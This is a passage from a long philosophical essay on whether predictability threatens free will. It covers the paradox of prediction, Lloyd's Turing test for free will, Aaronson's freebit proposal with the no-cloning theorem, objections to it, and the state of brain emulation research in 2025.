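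Misunderstanding determinism can also make people seem like incompatibilists. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe 2025) describes studies in which people say that in a deterministic universe a person's actions wouldn't depend on her beliefs and values. They don't make the same mistake about computers, whose output they think would still depend on their data and code. They also say that someone in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist one. Nahmias regards answers like these as a misreading of determinism, so he doesn't count them as evidence that people are incompatibilists. Knobe thinks they reveal an extreme view that people really hold, and that researchers shouldn't keep rewriting their stories until people stop expressing it.

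Lam and Yeung reviewed 36 psychological studies with 10,176 participants. They concluded that ordinary people mainly think of free will as the ability to choose according to their goals, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. They found the evidence about determinism inconclusive. Most of the samples came from the United States, and the review excluded experimental philosophy, where much of the dispute over determinism has taken place.

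The 91% figure therefore can't mean that nine in ten people are strong compatibilists, since many of them probably never imagined a Jill whose choices were completely predictable. The contrast with manipulation is better supported, because both teams found that people readily deny freedom to someone whose decisions another person controls. Popular opinion can't settle whether a predictable person is free, but it can help show whether Aaronson's question is a good replacement for the original one. If people still call Jill free after fully understanding that a machine can predict her, he is asking about something other than what they mean by free will.

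## Whether a person can defeat a prediction by learning of it

Jill, the voter in the scanning cap, can't trick the neuroscientists by changing her mind at the last second. But if they tell her they have predicted that she will vote Green, she can vote for somebody else. This doesn't necessarily show that nobody could have predicted her vote.

### A machine that does the opposite

A very simple machine can also defeat a prediction. It has a slot for a card marked A or B, and two lamps labelled A and B. A card marked A lights lamp B, and a card marked B lights lamp A. An engineer could build it from a switch and some wire, and nothing in it happens by chance. Suppose a forecaster must predict which lamp will light, write her prediction on a card and put the card in the slot. Her prediction will be wrong whichever letter she writes, because the card lights the other lamp.

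However much a forecaster knows, she can't give a correct forecast to a machine that reads it and does the opposite. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) let the forecaster know the exact state of the universe and calculate without limit. Her forecast *P* must match what the machine does, but the machine does not-*P*, so she has to solve *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. Suppose she writes A or B on a card, and the machine reads it and lights the other lamp. If she has agreed to write A whenever she can't find a correct answer, she knows that she will write A and that lamp B will light. But she can't put this knowledge on the card, because a card marked B would make the machine light lamp A.

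A colleague who watches in silence avoids this problem. He works out that she will write A, so he writes in his own notebook that lamp B will light.

Rummens and Cuypers conclude that an observer outside a deterministic universe could predict everything in it, but nothing inside it could. The past fixes both what the forecaster writes and which lamp lights, and nothing guarantees that the two will match. Their conclusion is correct, but their standard is very high, since a predictor inside the universe must be able to foresee every future event. One failure with one contrary machine rules that out, even though the silent colleague, who is also inside the universe, gets the lamp right every time.

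Aaronson's definition of a predictor also avoids the paradox. His predictor supplies a rule that covers every possible input, including a card in a slot. The rule "a card marked A lights lamp B, and a card marked B lights lamp A" perfectly predicts what the contrary machine will do. A scanner could likewise predict how Jill would respond to anything she might hear, including a forecast, as long as she didn't learn the rule.

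### Announced forecasts that come true

Some forecasts remain correct after they are announced. If somebody tells Ruth that she will return the wallet, she will probably agree and return it. Whether a forecast remains correct depends on how announcing it affects the action. If *f*(*P*) is what happens after someone announces *P*, a correct announcement has to satisfy *P* = *f*(*P*).

Herbert Simon showed that pollsters can sometimes correct for their own influence on voters. Suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent when the polls look good, and she gets 0.66 − 0.2*p* of the vote if a pollster announces a share of *p*. If the pollster announces 60%, she gets 54%, but if the pollster announces 55%, she gets exactly 55%. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, replied that voters may react abruptly when a forecast switches from one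 winner to the other. Suppose the candidate gets 48% if the pollster announces that she will win, and 52% otherwise. Then no announcement is correct, even if no voter cares about proving the pollster wrong.

### Popper and MacKay

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predicting machine cannot fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers report that he suggested such a machine can't describe its own act of describing and can't hold enough information about itself. He also used Gödel's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Popper thought that a computer could not predict whether it would be able to answer a question of this kind about its own later information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could respond to mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

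Popper's argument, if correct, shows only that machines can't fully predict themselves. It doesn't rule out a machine predicting a person. Popper wasn't trying to defend free will. The Information Philosopher quotes him as saying that he usually avoided the subject because he wasn't clear enough about what it meant.

The British brain researcher Donald MacKay wanted to defend the reality of human decisions. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagines a super-scientist who can calculate what will happen in a man's brain. If the scientist writes down how fast the man will breathe, he can allow for the man's excitement at reading the prediction. But suppose he describes the part of the brain that would change if the man believed the description. Believing it would then make it out of date. MacKay concludes that the description may be valid for the scientist but is not "the truth", because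 anyone would be right to believe the truth, and this man would be wrong to believe the description. The man can rightly believe that he has a decision to make and that it won't be made unless he makes it.

C. W. Hume, a member of the audience, asked about a scientist who tells a man that he will choose porridge, having worked out that the man will then choose prunes "out of cussedness". MacKay answered that the scientist's real forecast, prunes, would lose its validity if he told the man about it. That may be so, but the scientist kept that forecast from the man, and it was correct.

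MacKay's notion of truth is too strict. "Ted has no idea that his friends are planning a surprise party" can be true, even though Ted would make it false by believing it. MacKay's argument also works better for detailed descriptions of the brain than for choices, since Ruth can believe the forecast about the wallet and be right. He does show that people still have to decide after hearing a forecast. If they stop deliberating because a scientist has announced what they will choose, they may prove the scientist wrong.

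### Defying a forecast that nobody has announced

Scriven thought that even a forecaster who kept his predictions secret could not predict some choices. He imagined a person, whom later writers call the avoider, who wants above all to falsify any forecast of her choice. She knows everything the forecaster knows and has time to work out what it implies before she chooses. If it implied that she would choose A, she would discover this and choose B. Scriven concluded that the information, if true, can't imply any particular choice, so the forecaster can't use it to make even a secret prediction.

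Scriven also offered to prove that he could defy any forecast. Somebody guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching the forecast that an all-knowing psychologist would have made. After he has defied ten guesses, the chance that none of them matched the psychologist's forecast is 1 in 1,024. He admitted that this was a fairly trivial feat, and the machine with two lamps can do it too.

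His main argument is that the avoider can't reconstruct the forecast if the forecaster has a brain scan she has never seen. Scriven replied that she becomes unpredictable again once she has the scan too. That is true, but it doesn't help her while only the forecaster has it.

Scriven also tacitly assumes that the forecaster and the avoider can both finish their calculations. David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. The forecaster has to calculate what the avoider will do, including her attempt to reconstruct his forecast, while she has to calculate what he will do, including his attempt to allow for hers. Suppose each can finish only by doing more steps than the other can. Then they can't both finish. If the forecaster can do five million steps and the avoider three million, he finishes,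 she doesn't, and his forecast is right. If the numbers are reversed, she escapes. Without the premise, Scriven has shown that every possible forecaster could meet an avoider who escapes him, but not that any one avoider could escape every forecaster.

Rummens and Cuypers answer that speed doesn't matter if the forecaster has to reveal his forecast at a fixed time before the avoider acts. This works for announced forecasts, but when the forecaster says nothing, the avoider still has to out-calculate him. Rummens and Cuypers also correct Scriven's conclusion by pointing out that in a deterministic world, complete information about the past implies what the avoider will choose, even if neither she nor the forecaster can derive it in time.

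### Whether a determined world could contain a perfect forecaster

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when fed the forecast "green", and green when fed the forecast "red". Such a box is plainly possible in a deterministic world. Determinism therefore can't guarantee that something in the world could foresee everything, because connecting such a forecaster to the box would produce a contradiction.

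Ismael points out that no list of past events, however long, is enough to fix the future, because Newton's laws always allow an object missing from the list to arrive and change the outcome. A forecaster would also have to know that the list was complete, and nobody inside the universe can find that out. In a 2024 talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel*, she argues that no physical theory would allow the world to contain a demon like Laplace's.

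Some critics think there is nothing to explain, because a correct prediction that makes itself false is a contradiction whether or not the world is deterministic. For example, I can't correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast if hearing my prediction makes you skip them. Others object that the puzzle mixes mental and physical ideas, since a mark on a card is a prediction only to someone who reads it as one. Ismael can answer that she doesn't need the word "prediction", because the puzzle arises whenever a signal carrying enough information to fix an event reaches a system wired to prevent that event.

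The critics are right that the contradiction alone shows that no forecast can be correct if the box always defies it. Ismael's explanation is still useful against the assumption that a determined world must be able to contain an all-knowing forecaster. It matters much less for forecasts about one person over a few minutes, because unexpected influences from far away seldom affect such forecasts, and Aaronson lets his predictor see whatever reaches the person's brain.

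Ismael also compares deciding to a forecast that makes itself true. If someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct. Similarly, when Ted asks himself what he will decide, whatever he decides will be the correct answer. He can therefore choose the answer he likes best, but he can't learn it by waiting, because there is no answer unless he decides.

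### Lloyd's Turing test for free will

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd gives a different reason why people can't know their decisions in advance. He argues that no general method of predicting decisions is always at least as fast as making them.

We can imagine numbering every possible decider that answers yes or no within a certain time, and numbering the questions too. Silence counts as no, as in Lloyd's example of a dog that must fight if it hasn't decided to flee by a certain point.

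| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | No | No | **Yes** |
| Contrary decider | No | Yes | No |

The contrary decider answers question 1 with the opposite of decider 1's answer, question 2 with the opposite of decider 2's answer, and so on. If a method could predict any decider's answer within the time limit, the contrary decider could use it to find each answer and reverse it, and would also finish in time. So it would be on the list, say at number 57. But then its answer to question 57 would have to be the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts. If deciders have no time limit, a theorem of Turing's implies that no general method can even determine whether a decider will ever decide.

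The proof treats people as Turing machines, Turing's mathematical model of a computer, which *Free agency and determinism* (2021) describes as an idealisation. But the words "general" and "sometimes" limit the result more. For years Lloyd and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew that he would. Her method only had to work for Lloyd's lunch orders, not for every possible decider. He could have used it himself, since glancing at his old receipts would have taken less time than reading the menu. So the theorem doesn't rule out people predicting a particular decision faster than they can make it.

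Lloyd's test has four questions, which people put to themselves:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model my own behaviour, at least partly, and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Lloyd thinks anyone who can honestly answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe they have free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself. He thinks a phone's operating system seems to meet the criteria, though he doesn't suggest it is conscious. The test is for belief in one's own free will, and Lloyd accepts that a decision can remain open to the person making it even if a neuroscientist has already predicted it correctly.

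Not knowing what one will decide can't fully explain the feeling of being free. A woman multiplying 47 by 86 on paper doesn't know the answer until she has worked it out, but she doesn't feel that the answer is up to her. The participants in Deery, Bedke and Nichols's studies also treated the openness they felt as more than ignorance of what would happen.

Ismael objects that calculation speed is irrelevant. If Ted could quickly simulate his decision, he could look at the result and do the opposite. She thinks this ability to defy any forecast he learns of better explains why he feels free. But when Ted goes to the fridge, he has no forecast to defy, and he still feels that he could stay on the sofa. Deery's suggestion that planners treat their own choices as variables they can set fits that case better.

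### Keeping the forecast in a sealed envelope

Aaronson doesn't think this does much to protect free will. Bob's freedom seems more at risk if Alice can predict him than if he can predict himself, and Alice doesn't have to tell him what she expects. She can seal her forecast in an envelope and let him open it after he has acted. Aaronson thinks that if her forecasts were reliably right, reading them afterward would probably change Bob's view of himself just as radically as knowing them in advance.

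If they worry that somebody will open or switch the envelope, Alice can use a cryptographic commitment. In one common version, she joins her forecast to a long random number, puts both through a public scrambling function and gives Bob the resulting string of characters. He can't work backwards from the string to the forecast. Without the random number, he could scramble "A" and "B" himself and see which one matched. After he acts, Alice reveals the forecast and the number, and Bob scrambles them again to check that he gets the same string. If he does, she hasn't changed her forecast, because finding another forecast and number that produce that string is practically impossible. Bob should also make sure that she committed to only one forecast, or she could commit to both and reveal whichever turned out right.

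The contrary machine can also be predicted if the prediction is kept secret. With no card in the slot, it has no prediction to reverse, so it has to follow some other rule, such as lighting lamp A. A forecaster who knows the rule can put "A" in an envelope and be right every time.

Hiding the forecast in an envelope doesn't stop Scriven's avoider, who works it out without reading it. To predict such a person, Alice needs more computing power than that person has, though Aaronson points out that she needs only a little more. If *n* is the length of the input, a single program can simulate every program that takes *n*² steps while taking only about *n*^2.0001 steps itself. Such formulas apply to very long inputs and ignore constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate how big a computer would have to be to outpace Ted's brain. But they show that theorems like Lloyd's don't rule out prediction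 by a sufficiently powerful computer. To work out the forecast himself, Ted would have to obtain his own brain scan and repeat the computer's calculation before he got up from the sofa.

### What the power to defy a forecast is worth

The paradox of prediction helps dispel the fear that, if the future were fixed, anyone who learned their fate would be carried helplessly towards it, as in a Greek tragedy. If neuroscientists tell Jill that she will vote Green and she wants to prove them wrong, she can do so even if determinism is true. Ismael (2016) argues in *The Paradox of Predictability* that this kind of freedom is compatible with deterministic laws.

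But a switch and two lamps have the same power, and nobody thinks they are free. Rummens and Cuypers deny that unpredictability is either necessary or sufficient for freedom, but they suggest that people may still have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the forecasts they hear. Unlike the lamps, Jill can ask herself whether embarrassing the neuroscientists is worth voting for a candidate she likes less. This ability looks like the control that compatibilists value, and she would have it even if nobody had made a forecast.

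The paradox and Lloyd's theorem limit what people can foresee about themselves and what predictions others can truthfully announce to them. Neither prevents neuroscientists from predicting Jill's vote if they say nothing until the polls have closed. If prediction threatens her freedom, protecting it would require stopping them from getting the information they need about her brain. Aaronson therefore sets the computational limits aside and turns to physics.

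## Whether physics allows a person to be copied or predicted

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing argued that a suitably programmed computer would behave like a brain. His argument depended on the brain being a machine whose behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation", and he admitted that people could reasonably challenge this. Nobody knew how to do the calculation, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics made such predictions impossible.

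Aaronson, who quotes the talk, distinguishes between two things a computer could do: pass for a human, or reproduce one particular brain. Passing for a human doesn't require predicting what Ted will say, but reproducing Ted's brain requires extracting the relevant details from it. Whether physics allows that depends on how small those details are.

### How much detail a copy would need

Suppose a machine records every neuron in Ted's brain, every synapse (a connection between neurons) and the strength of each synapse. That record may contain everything that affects his memory and thinking. The smaller-scale jostling of molecules might affect his neurons only as noise with fixed odds. If so, his brain has what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". Computers have such a layer, so anyone can copy the files on a memory stick without knowing the states of its atoms. Each stored bit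 depends only on whether a tiny region holds a lot of electric charge or a little.

Alternatively, Ted's choices might depend on much smaller details. A machine that recorded only his neurons and synapses would then produce someone who resembled Ted but chose differently, or with different odds. Known physics is consistent with either possibility, and Aaronson thinks nobody yet knows which is true.

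Quantum mechanics forbids a faithful copy of a person only if the details relevant to thought are themselves unknown quantum states. Many molecular facts, such as how many receptor proteins sit at a synapse, are ordinary facts that a fine enough instrument might read without disturbing anything important. So a faithful copy could need a great deal of molecular detail and still be possible. In his 2024 talk he overlooks this when he describes the choice as one between neurons and molecules, and says that quantum mechanics would rule out a copy that had to be accurate down to the molecules. He is more careful in the 2013 essay, where he allows that the smallest details relevant to thought may be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which quantum mechanics prevents copying.

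### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

A quantum bit, or qubit, is a physical system with two basic states, written [0] and [1]. A photon polarised vertically or horizontally is an example. A qubit can also be in a blend of the two, α[0] + β[1]. If α and β are real numbers, a measurement gives 0 with probability α² and 1 with probability β². The measurement also destroys the blend, so we get only a single 0 or 1 from it, even though α and β could have had infinitely many values.

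The proof uses one rule of quantum mechanics. If a process turns [0] into X and [1] into Y, it must turn the blend α[0] + β[1] into αX + βY. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one.

1. The machine turns [0] into [0][0] and [1] into [1][1].
2. By the rule, it turns α[0] + β[1] into α[0][0] + β[1][1].
3. Two real copies would be (α[0] + β[1])(α[0] + β[1]), which multiplies out to α²[0][0] + αβ[0][1] + αβ[1][0] + β²[1][1].
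4. The results in steps 2 and 3 match only if α or β is zero, which means that the qubit wasn't a blend.

So no machine can copy every qubit. The failure is easy to observe with an equal blend, because the machine's two qubits always give the same result when measured, while two real copies would disagree half the time.

According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. People can still copy a state they know how to prepare by preparing it again. And if nature supplied the same unknown state thousands of times, physicists could work out what it was by measuring many examples. The theorem therefore rules out copying a state that occurs only once and whose origin nobody knows.

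Physicists can still move such a state. In quantum teleportation, a sender who shares entangled particles with a receiver measures the state, which destroys the original, and transmits the result as ordinary data. The receiver uses the data to recreate the state. If a person's identity depended on states like these, a traveller who teleported to Mars would leave nobody behind on Earth, so the question of whether to kill the original wouldn't arise. In *Scott Aaronson on free will*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, Aaronson says he finds this hardly more perplexing than boarding a plane in Newark and getting off in Los Angeles.

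Cryptographers have also used the theorem to design objects that respond to the outside world in complicated ways while hiding the information needed to predict their responses. According to Aaronson, researchers have shown this is possible in at least a few special cases. A brain could be such an object, but nobody has shown that it is.

One sceptic told Aaronson that human brains will stay unpredictable for plenty of ordinary reasons, so there is no need to invoke the no-cloning theorem. Aaronson answers that future technology might overcome any ordinary obstacle, perhaps with tiny robots that scan the brain from inside. Only an obstacle in the laws of physics would be permanent, and he knows of no suitable one outside quantum mechanics.

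### How a single photon could change a decision

In 1932 Turing wrote, in a letter to a dead friend's mother, that the will may determine what atoms do in a small part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies this. Amplification makes sense even if no will acts on the atoms.

A neuron fires when tiny gates in its membrane, called sodium-ion channels, open and let electrically charged sodium atoms through. In neuroscientists' standard models, these channels open and close partly at random. Aaronson describes how a single photon might open a channel that would otherwise have stayed shut. An electron absorbs the photon, which slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near the channel. The channel opens, the neuron fires and sets off others, and eventually the person does something different.

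Even if such chains of events occur, it matters how long they take. Aaronson says that a delay of ten seconds would suit his theory but a year would not. Suppose a disturbance must grow a trillionfold before it can affect a decision, which takes about 40 doublings. If it doubles every hundredth of a second, it needs 0.4 seconds. If it doubles every hour, it needs about 40 hours, so the photon that sent Ted to the fridge would have reached him nearly two days earlier.

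The photon must also have no other large effects. If it changed something measurable outside Ted's brain, a forecaster could measure that and learn about the photon without touching him.

The philosopher Mark Balaguer asked several neuroscientists whether the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events. Christof Koch replied that neuroscientists did not know how much of it was amplified quantum fluctuation and how much was ordinary molecular motion. Sebastian Seung thought it was more a question for physicists. Haim Sompolinsky doubts that quantum fluctuations matter to thought, but he concluded that science could not rule out choices that earlier brain processes only partly determine. These answers all predate Aaronson's essay, and their uncertainty does not make amplification more likely.

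People who connect the brain with quantum mechanics often make the more ambitious claim that the brain is a quantum computer. Such a computer must keep many particles in a delicate joint blend of states while it calculates. Contact with the surroundings ruins the blend, which is called decoherence. When Aaronson wrote, such states could generally survive for at most a few seconds in laboratories near absolute zero, so it would be close to miraculous if they lasted in a warm, wet brain. He cites a 1999 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark as perhaps the most detailed version of this argument, and agrees that the brain is not a quantum computer. He adds that people are bad at the tasks quantum computers are good at, such as factoring large numbers.

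Tegmark's argument doesn't count against amplification. A Geiger counter turns the decay of one atom into an audible click at room temperature without needing to preserve any blend of states. But decoherence makes it hard to see how a brain could store an unknown quantum state for years. The surroundings would soon turn the state into an ordinary fact that an instrument could in principle record, so uncopyable states would probably have to keep arriving from outside the brain.

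### Unknown states from the early universe

Even if quantum events tip some of Ted's decisions, he may still be predictable in the sense that matters to Aaronson, who doesn't count randomness with known odds as freedom. Quantum mechanics gives the odds for any measurement on a known state. For example, a photon polarised at 30 degrees to a filter has a 75% chance of getting through, because the probability is the square of the cosine of the angle. Balaguer, Koch and the philosopher Robert Kane have suggested that quantum chance could itself leave room for free will, but Aaronson thinks they are mistaken.

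If nobody knows the angle, however, the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, so a forecaster doesn't know the odds or the outcome. Aaronson looks for Knightian uncertainty in these unknown starting states rather than in the dice-like randomness of measurement.

Such ignorance is often temporary. In one of Aaronson's examples, physicists detect a beam of photons whose polarisation drifts in a way they can't explain. They then discover that the photons come from a laser in another room, and that the laser is drifting. A forecaster could have measured the laser without disturbing the photons and worked out the odds. He calls a fact like the laser's setting a past macroscopic determinant. A state that has one doesn't supply Knightian uncertainty, even if nobody measured the determinant.

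He calls a qubit with no such determinant a "freebit". Its history goes back to the beginning of the universe without passing through anything, such as a laser, that a forecaster could have inspected. Nobody could copy a freebit or look up how it was prepared. In what he calls the freebit picture, he proposes that freebits reach people's brains and chaos amplifies their effects, so that nobody could have known the odds of some human decisions.

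It is unclear whether any freebits exist. Sunlight makes up most of the light that reaches Earth, but it is a poor candidate because physicists understand the sun well. A better candidate is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation many of whose photons have probably travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But the hot gas that emitted them might be a macroscopic determinant. And if these photons made people free, someone deep in a mine, where the radiation can't reach, would seem to lose their freedom while they were there. Aaronson accepts that the microwave background can't be the full explanation.

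The physicist Victor Stenger argued that the early universe was too hot to have any interesting structure, so its state was essentially random. Aaronson replies that this would make the universe maximally disordered at the Big Bang, whereas the second law of thermodynamics implies that its disorder was lowest then. The reply weakens Stenger's argument, but it provides no evidence that any unknown state from that time reaches anyone's brain.

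Freebits also give Aaronson a way to resist the consequence argument, which relies on the premise that nobody today can alter the remote past. The basic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Following the philosopher Carl Hoefer, he suggests that we may therefore say Ted's choice explains the freebit's earlier state, instead of the other way round. He allows this only for microscopic states that have left no record elsewhere, so a choice made today can't explain an event like the extinction of the dinosaurs. The no-cloning theorem prevents contradictions, since an unknown state that has determined Ted's choice can't also leave an independent record that conflicts with it.

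This is consistent, but it may not give Ted any power he lacked. A commenter in *Scott Aaronson on free will* points out that if deterministic laws work both forward and backward in time, facts about the present, including our choices, logically determine the whole past. Most people who hear this don't conclude that they control the past, so they would need a further reason to say that Ted controls a freebit.

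### Advertisers, the weather and a gerbil

Aaronson accepts that people are predictable up to a point. Advertisers manipulate them all the time, and it is extremely unlikely that the head of General Motors will come to work naked tomorrow. But he suspects that a machine would only slightly shake people's belief in their own freedom if it correctly predicted their dinner orders and choice of socks but was regularly wrong about their most important decisions. He adds that investors, pundits and intelligence analysts keep failing to foresee what people will do.

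Pundits' failed predictions are weak evidence for freebits, because pundits would fail just as often if the brain had a clean digital layer that nobody had yet scanned. Aaronson concedes that a capacity for unpredictability can't be very important if almost everybody runs on autopilot almost all the time.

The weather is chaotic too, yet nobody thinks it has free will. Aaronson answers that the weather is unpredictable in a merely probabilistic way. Suppose a supercomputer measures the atmosphere as precisely as quantum mechanics allows and gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a given day next year. Adding one butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, because that figure already averages over a huge number of possible histories. He thinks brains may be different because a neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold, so a tiny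 push at the right moment could change the odds of what a person does. One neuron's firing could also lead to a bad decision that affects the rest of someone's life, whereas a butterfly won't alter the long-run frequency of storms.

Thresholds help less than this suggests, because neurons are noisy. Suppose a neuron's input is exactly at the threshold on average, and molecular noise typically adds or subtracts about one unit at random. Without the noise, a freebit that added a thousandth of a unit would make the neuron fire. With the noise, it raises the chance of firing only from 50% to about 50.04%. Chaos may later magnify the freebit's effect, but it magnifies the noise too, so the effect could still be lost, just as the butterfly's is. Lasting consequences don't settle the matter either, because a spin of a roulette wheel can ruin a gambler for life even though its odds are known.

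Aaronson considers the gerbil objection the most serious one aimed at freebits in particular. In this thought experiment, a computer runs a program that converses as well as a person. Sensors send the movements of a gerbil in a box to the computer, which uses them to break ties when two options look equally good. If the odds of the gerbil's movements can't be known, the whole system seems to meet all of Aaronson's requirements. Without the gerbil, anyone who has a copy of the program can predict it. The objection is that it is absurd to think a gerbil that knows nothing of its role could give a computer freedom, so there seems to be no reason to think unpredictable noise in a brain could give a person freedom.

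He answers that an engineer can swap the gerbil for another gerbil or a random-number generator and the computer will still run the same program, so the gerbil is part of the computer's surroundings. But in a brain, perhaps nobody could replace the source of unpredictability without damaging memory or thought.

That may be true of noise produced by the brain's own structure. But freebits are supposed to come from the early universe, which makes them at least as external as the gerbil. If the microwave background supplied them, going down a mine would cut a person off from them, much like disconnecting the gerbil, yet people can still think in mines. Aaronson needs states that come from outside, that no forecaster can trace, and that are still inseparable from a person's thinking, but he has not identified any.

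Even an inseparable freebit might give a person no control. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines wondering whether to eat a berry and then realising that it is deadly. Ideally, the realisation would make it certain that the commenter won't eat the berry. If eating it were still a wide-open possibility, the commenter would have lost control. Aaronson can say that freebits matter only when the reasons are evenly balanced, but the gerbil also intervenes only in those cases.

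### A learner that considers every program

Some critics think they can rule out Knightian uncertainty with mathematics alone. They imagine a person's yes-or-no decisions written as a string of 0s and 1s, and a learner that considers every computer program that could produce such a string.

In a simple version, the learner gives each program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that short programs count for more. In a suitable programming language, the weights add up to at most 1. Before each decision, the learner predicts whatever the programs with most of the weight predict. Afterwards it discards every program that was wrong. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining weight, so after *k* mistakes at most 2⁻ᵏ is left. But if some program of *L* bits generates the person's decisions, the learner never discards it, and at least 2⁻ᴸ is always left. The learner therefore makes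 at most *L* mistakes, however long the person lives.

A similar result holds if the programs may use random numbers. The critics conclude that this learner can predict a person except to the extent that the person is random, which leaves no third possibility for Aaronson to call freedom.

Aaronson notes that a sequence no program can generate would defeat the learner, but he is reluctant to suppose that nature contains any. His main reply is that *L* may be enormous. Suppose that describing everything of interest about a brain takes 10¹⁴ bits, roughly one per synapse, which he thinks is an underestimate. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so this is about 40,000 bits per second of life. The learner could be wrong about every decision a person ever made and still be within its guarantee. It could also never be sure that it had found the right program, since the next decision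 might always prove it wrong.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to predict people just by watching them. But a forecaster with a brain scanner wouldn't need to learn those bits from behaviour. At one bit per synapse, they would fit on a single large hard drive, and if a machine could read them directly, the person could no longer surprise the forecaster. A computer with the same amount of memory could surprise the learner just as often, and Aaronson counts computers as mechanistic. His reply defeats the critics' argument, but it doesn't make it any more likely that people are unpredictable in principle.

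### A child whose quantum state somebody knows

Vanessa Kosoy, who argued that a person who acts for reasons is largely predictable, proposed another thought experiment in the comments on Aaronson's podcast post. An evil scientist kidnaps a baby, Alice, replaces whatever unknown quantum state is supposed to matter in her brain with one he has prepared and recorded, and returns her. Since the original state was arbitrary, nobody notices any difference. Alice grows up and marries Bob, but the scientist's records would allow him to copy her. Kosoy asks whether Bob should stop loving Alice if he finds out, and whether she would suddenly become conscious if an explosion destroyed the records.

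Like Kosoy's question about men's and women's brains, the example is a very strong argument against the idea that unknown quantum states make someone conscious or a person. Aaronson accepts that quantum effects in a brain can't by themselves affect anyone's moral status, but he replies that being copyable matters in other ways. Suppose somebody shows him a warehouse holding a thousand identical copies of a person he loves, shoots a few and offers to print more. He would no longer think of that person as irreplaceable, and he could erase any copy's memory of something bad he had done to it.

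Kosoy responds that this depends on whether people can make copies in practice, while his theory is about what is possible in principle. She adds that people with amnesia already lose stretches of memory, and that being able to erase Alice's memories doesn't give Bob the right to do so. These are good replies. Bob may grieve less for a copy if he has others, but that doesn't show that any of them is less of a person.

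The example is incomplete when applied to freedom because, in Aaronson's account, particles in unknown states enter people's skulls throughout their lives. After one replacement in infancy, Alice would be exposed to new ones the next day, and the scientist's records would soon be out of date. To keep her predictable, he would have to control every relevant particle that reached her for the rest of her life.

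If he does, the explosion makes no difference to whether Alice is free in Aaronson's sense, because the settings of the scientist's equipment were past macroscopic determinants. A forecaster could have measured them, even if nobody can now.

A harder case for Aaronson is a second woman, physically identical to Alice down to the last particle, who received the same quantum states from nature. The two women have the same odds of making any choice, but someone could have known Alice's odds and not the other woman's, so only the other woman would have Knightian freedom. This is reasonable for a property like secrecy. If two people have the same password and a thief has seen where one of them wrote it down, only she is at risk. It is much harder to believe that one of two identical women has more control over her life because of where her particles came from. Predictability remains a scientific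 question, but Kosoy's example is a strong reason to doubt that free will requires unpredictability.

Alice couldn't use introspection to discover what had happened to her either. In *Scott Aaronson on free will*, a commenter imagines making two copies of a mind and adding freebits to one, then asks whether either copy could accurately report which it was. Aaronson answers that nobody will ever learn by examining their own experience whether they can be copied. He thinks we might find out by studying how microscopic noise affects sodium-ion channels.

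### What brain mapping had achieved by 2025

Brain emulation researchers are already trying to find out how much detail matters. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. It distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary doesn't mention.

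By 2025, researchers had fully mapped the wiring of several adult fruit fly brains. They had also imaged the whole brains of several young zebrafish in enough detail to see synapses, and were correcting errors in the maps. The cost had fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first such map, of a tiny worm, to about $100 for the fish. At that price, mapping a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain, with about 86 billion, would cost $8.6 trillion. Those figures are probably too low, because mammals' neurons are large and complicated in shape, which makes the maps harder to correct. The data for even a small mammal's brain could reach an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

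Recording a living brain is harder than mapping a dead one. Researchers could follow the activity of nearly all the neurons in a young zebrafish and about a million in a mouse's cortex, but the method was too slow to detect every firing. No method could record every firing in more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

Models based on the fly's wiring reproduce some known patterns of activity in its brain, and models of the worm reproduce particular behaviours. This is some evidence that neurons and synapses determine much of an animal's brain activity and behaviour, but the models are far from predicting what an individual fly will do. Engineers have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with greatly simplified neurons, so the size of these simulations is little evidence about whether anyone could copy a person.

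Most wiring maps leave out the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Most models also omit the chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether an emulation will need such details, or even the states of individual molecules, and call this "a strictly empirical question".

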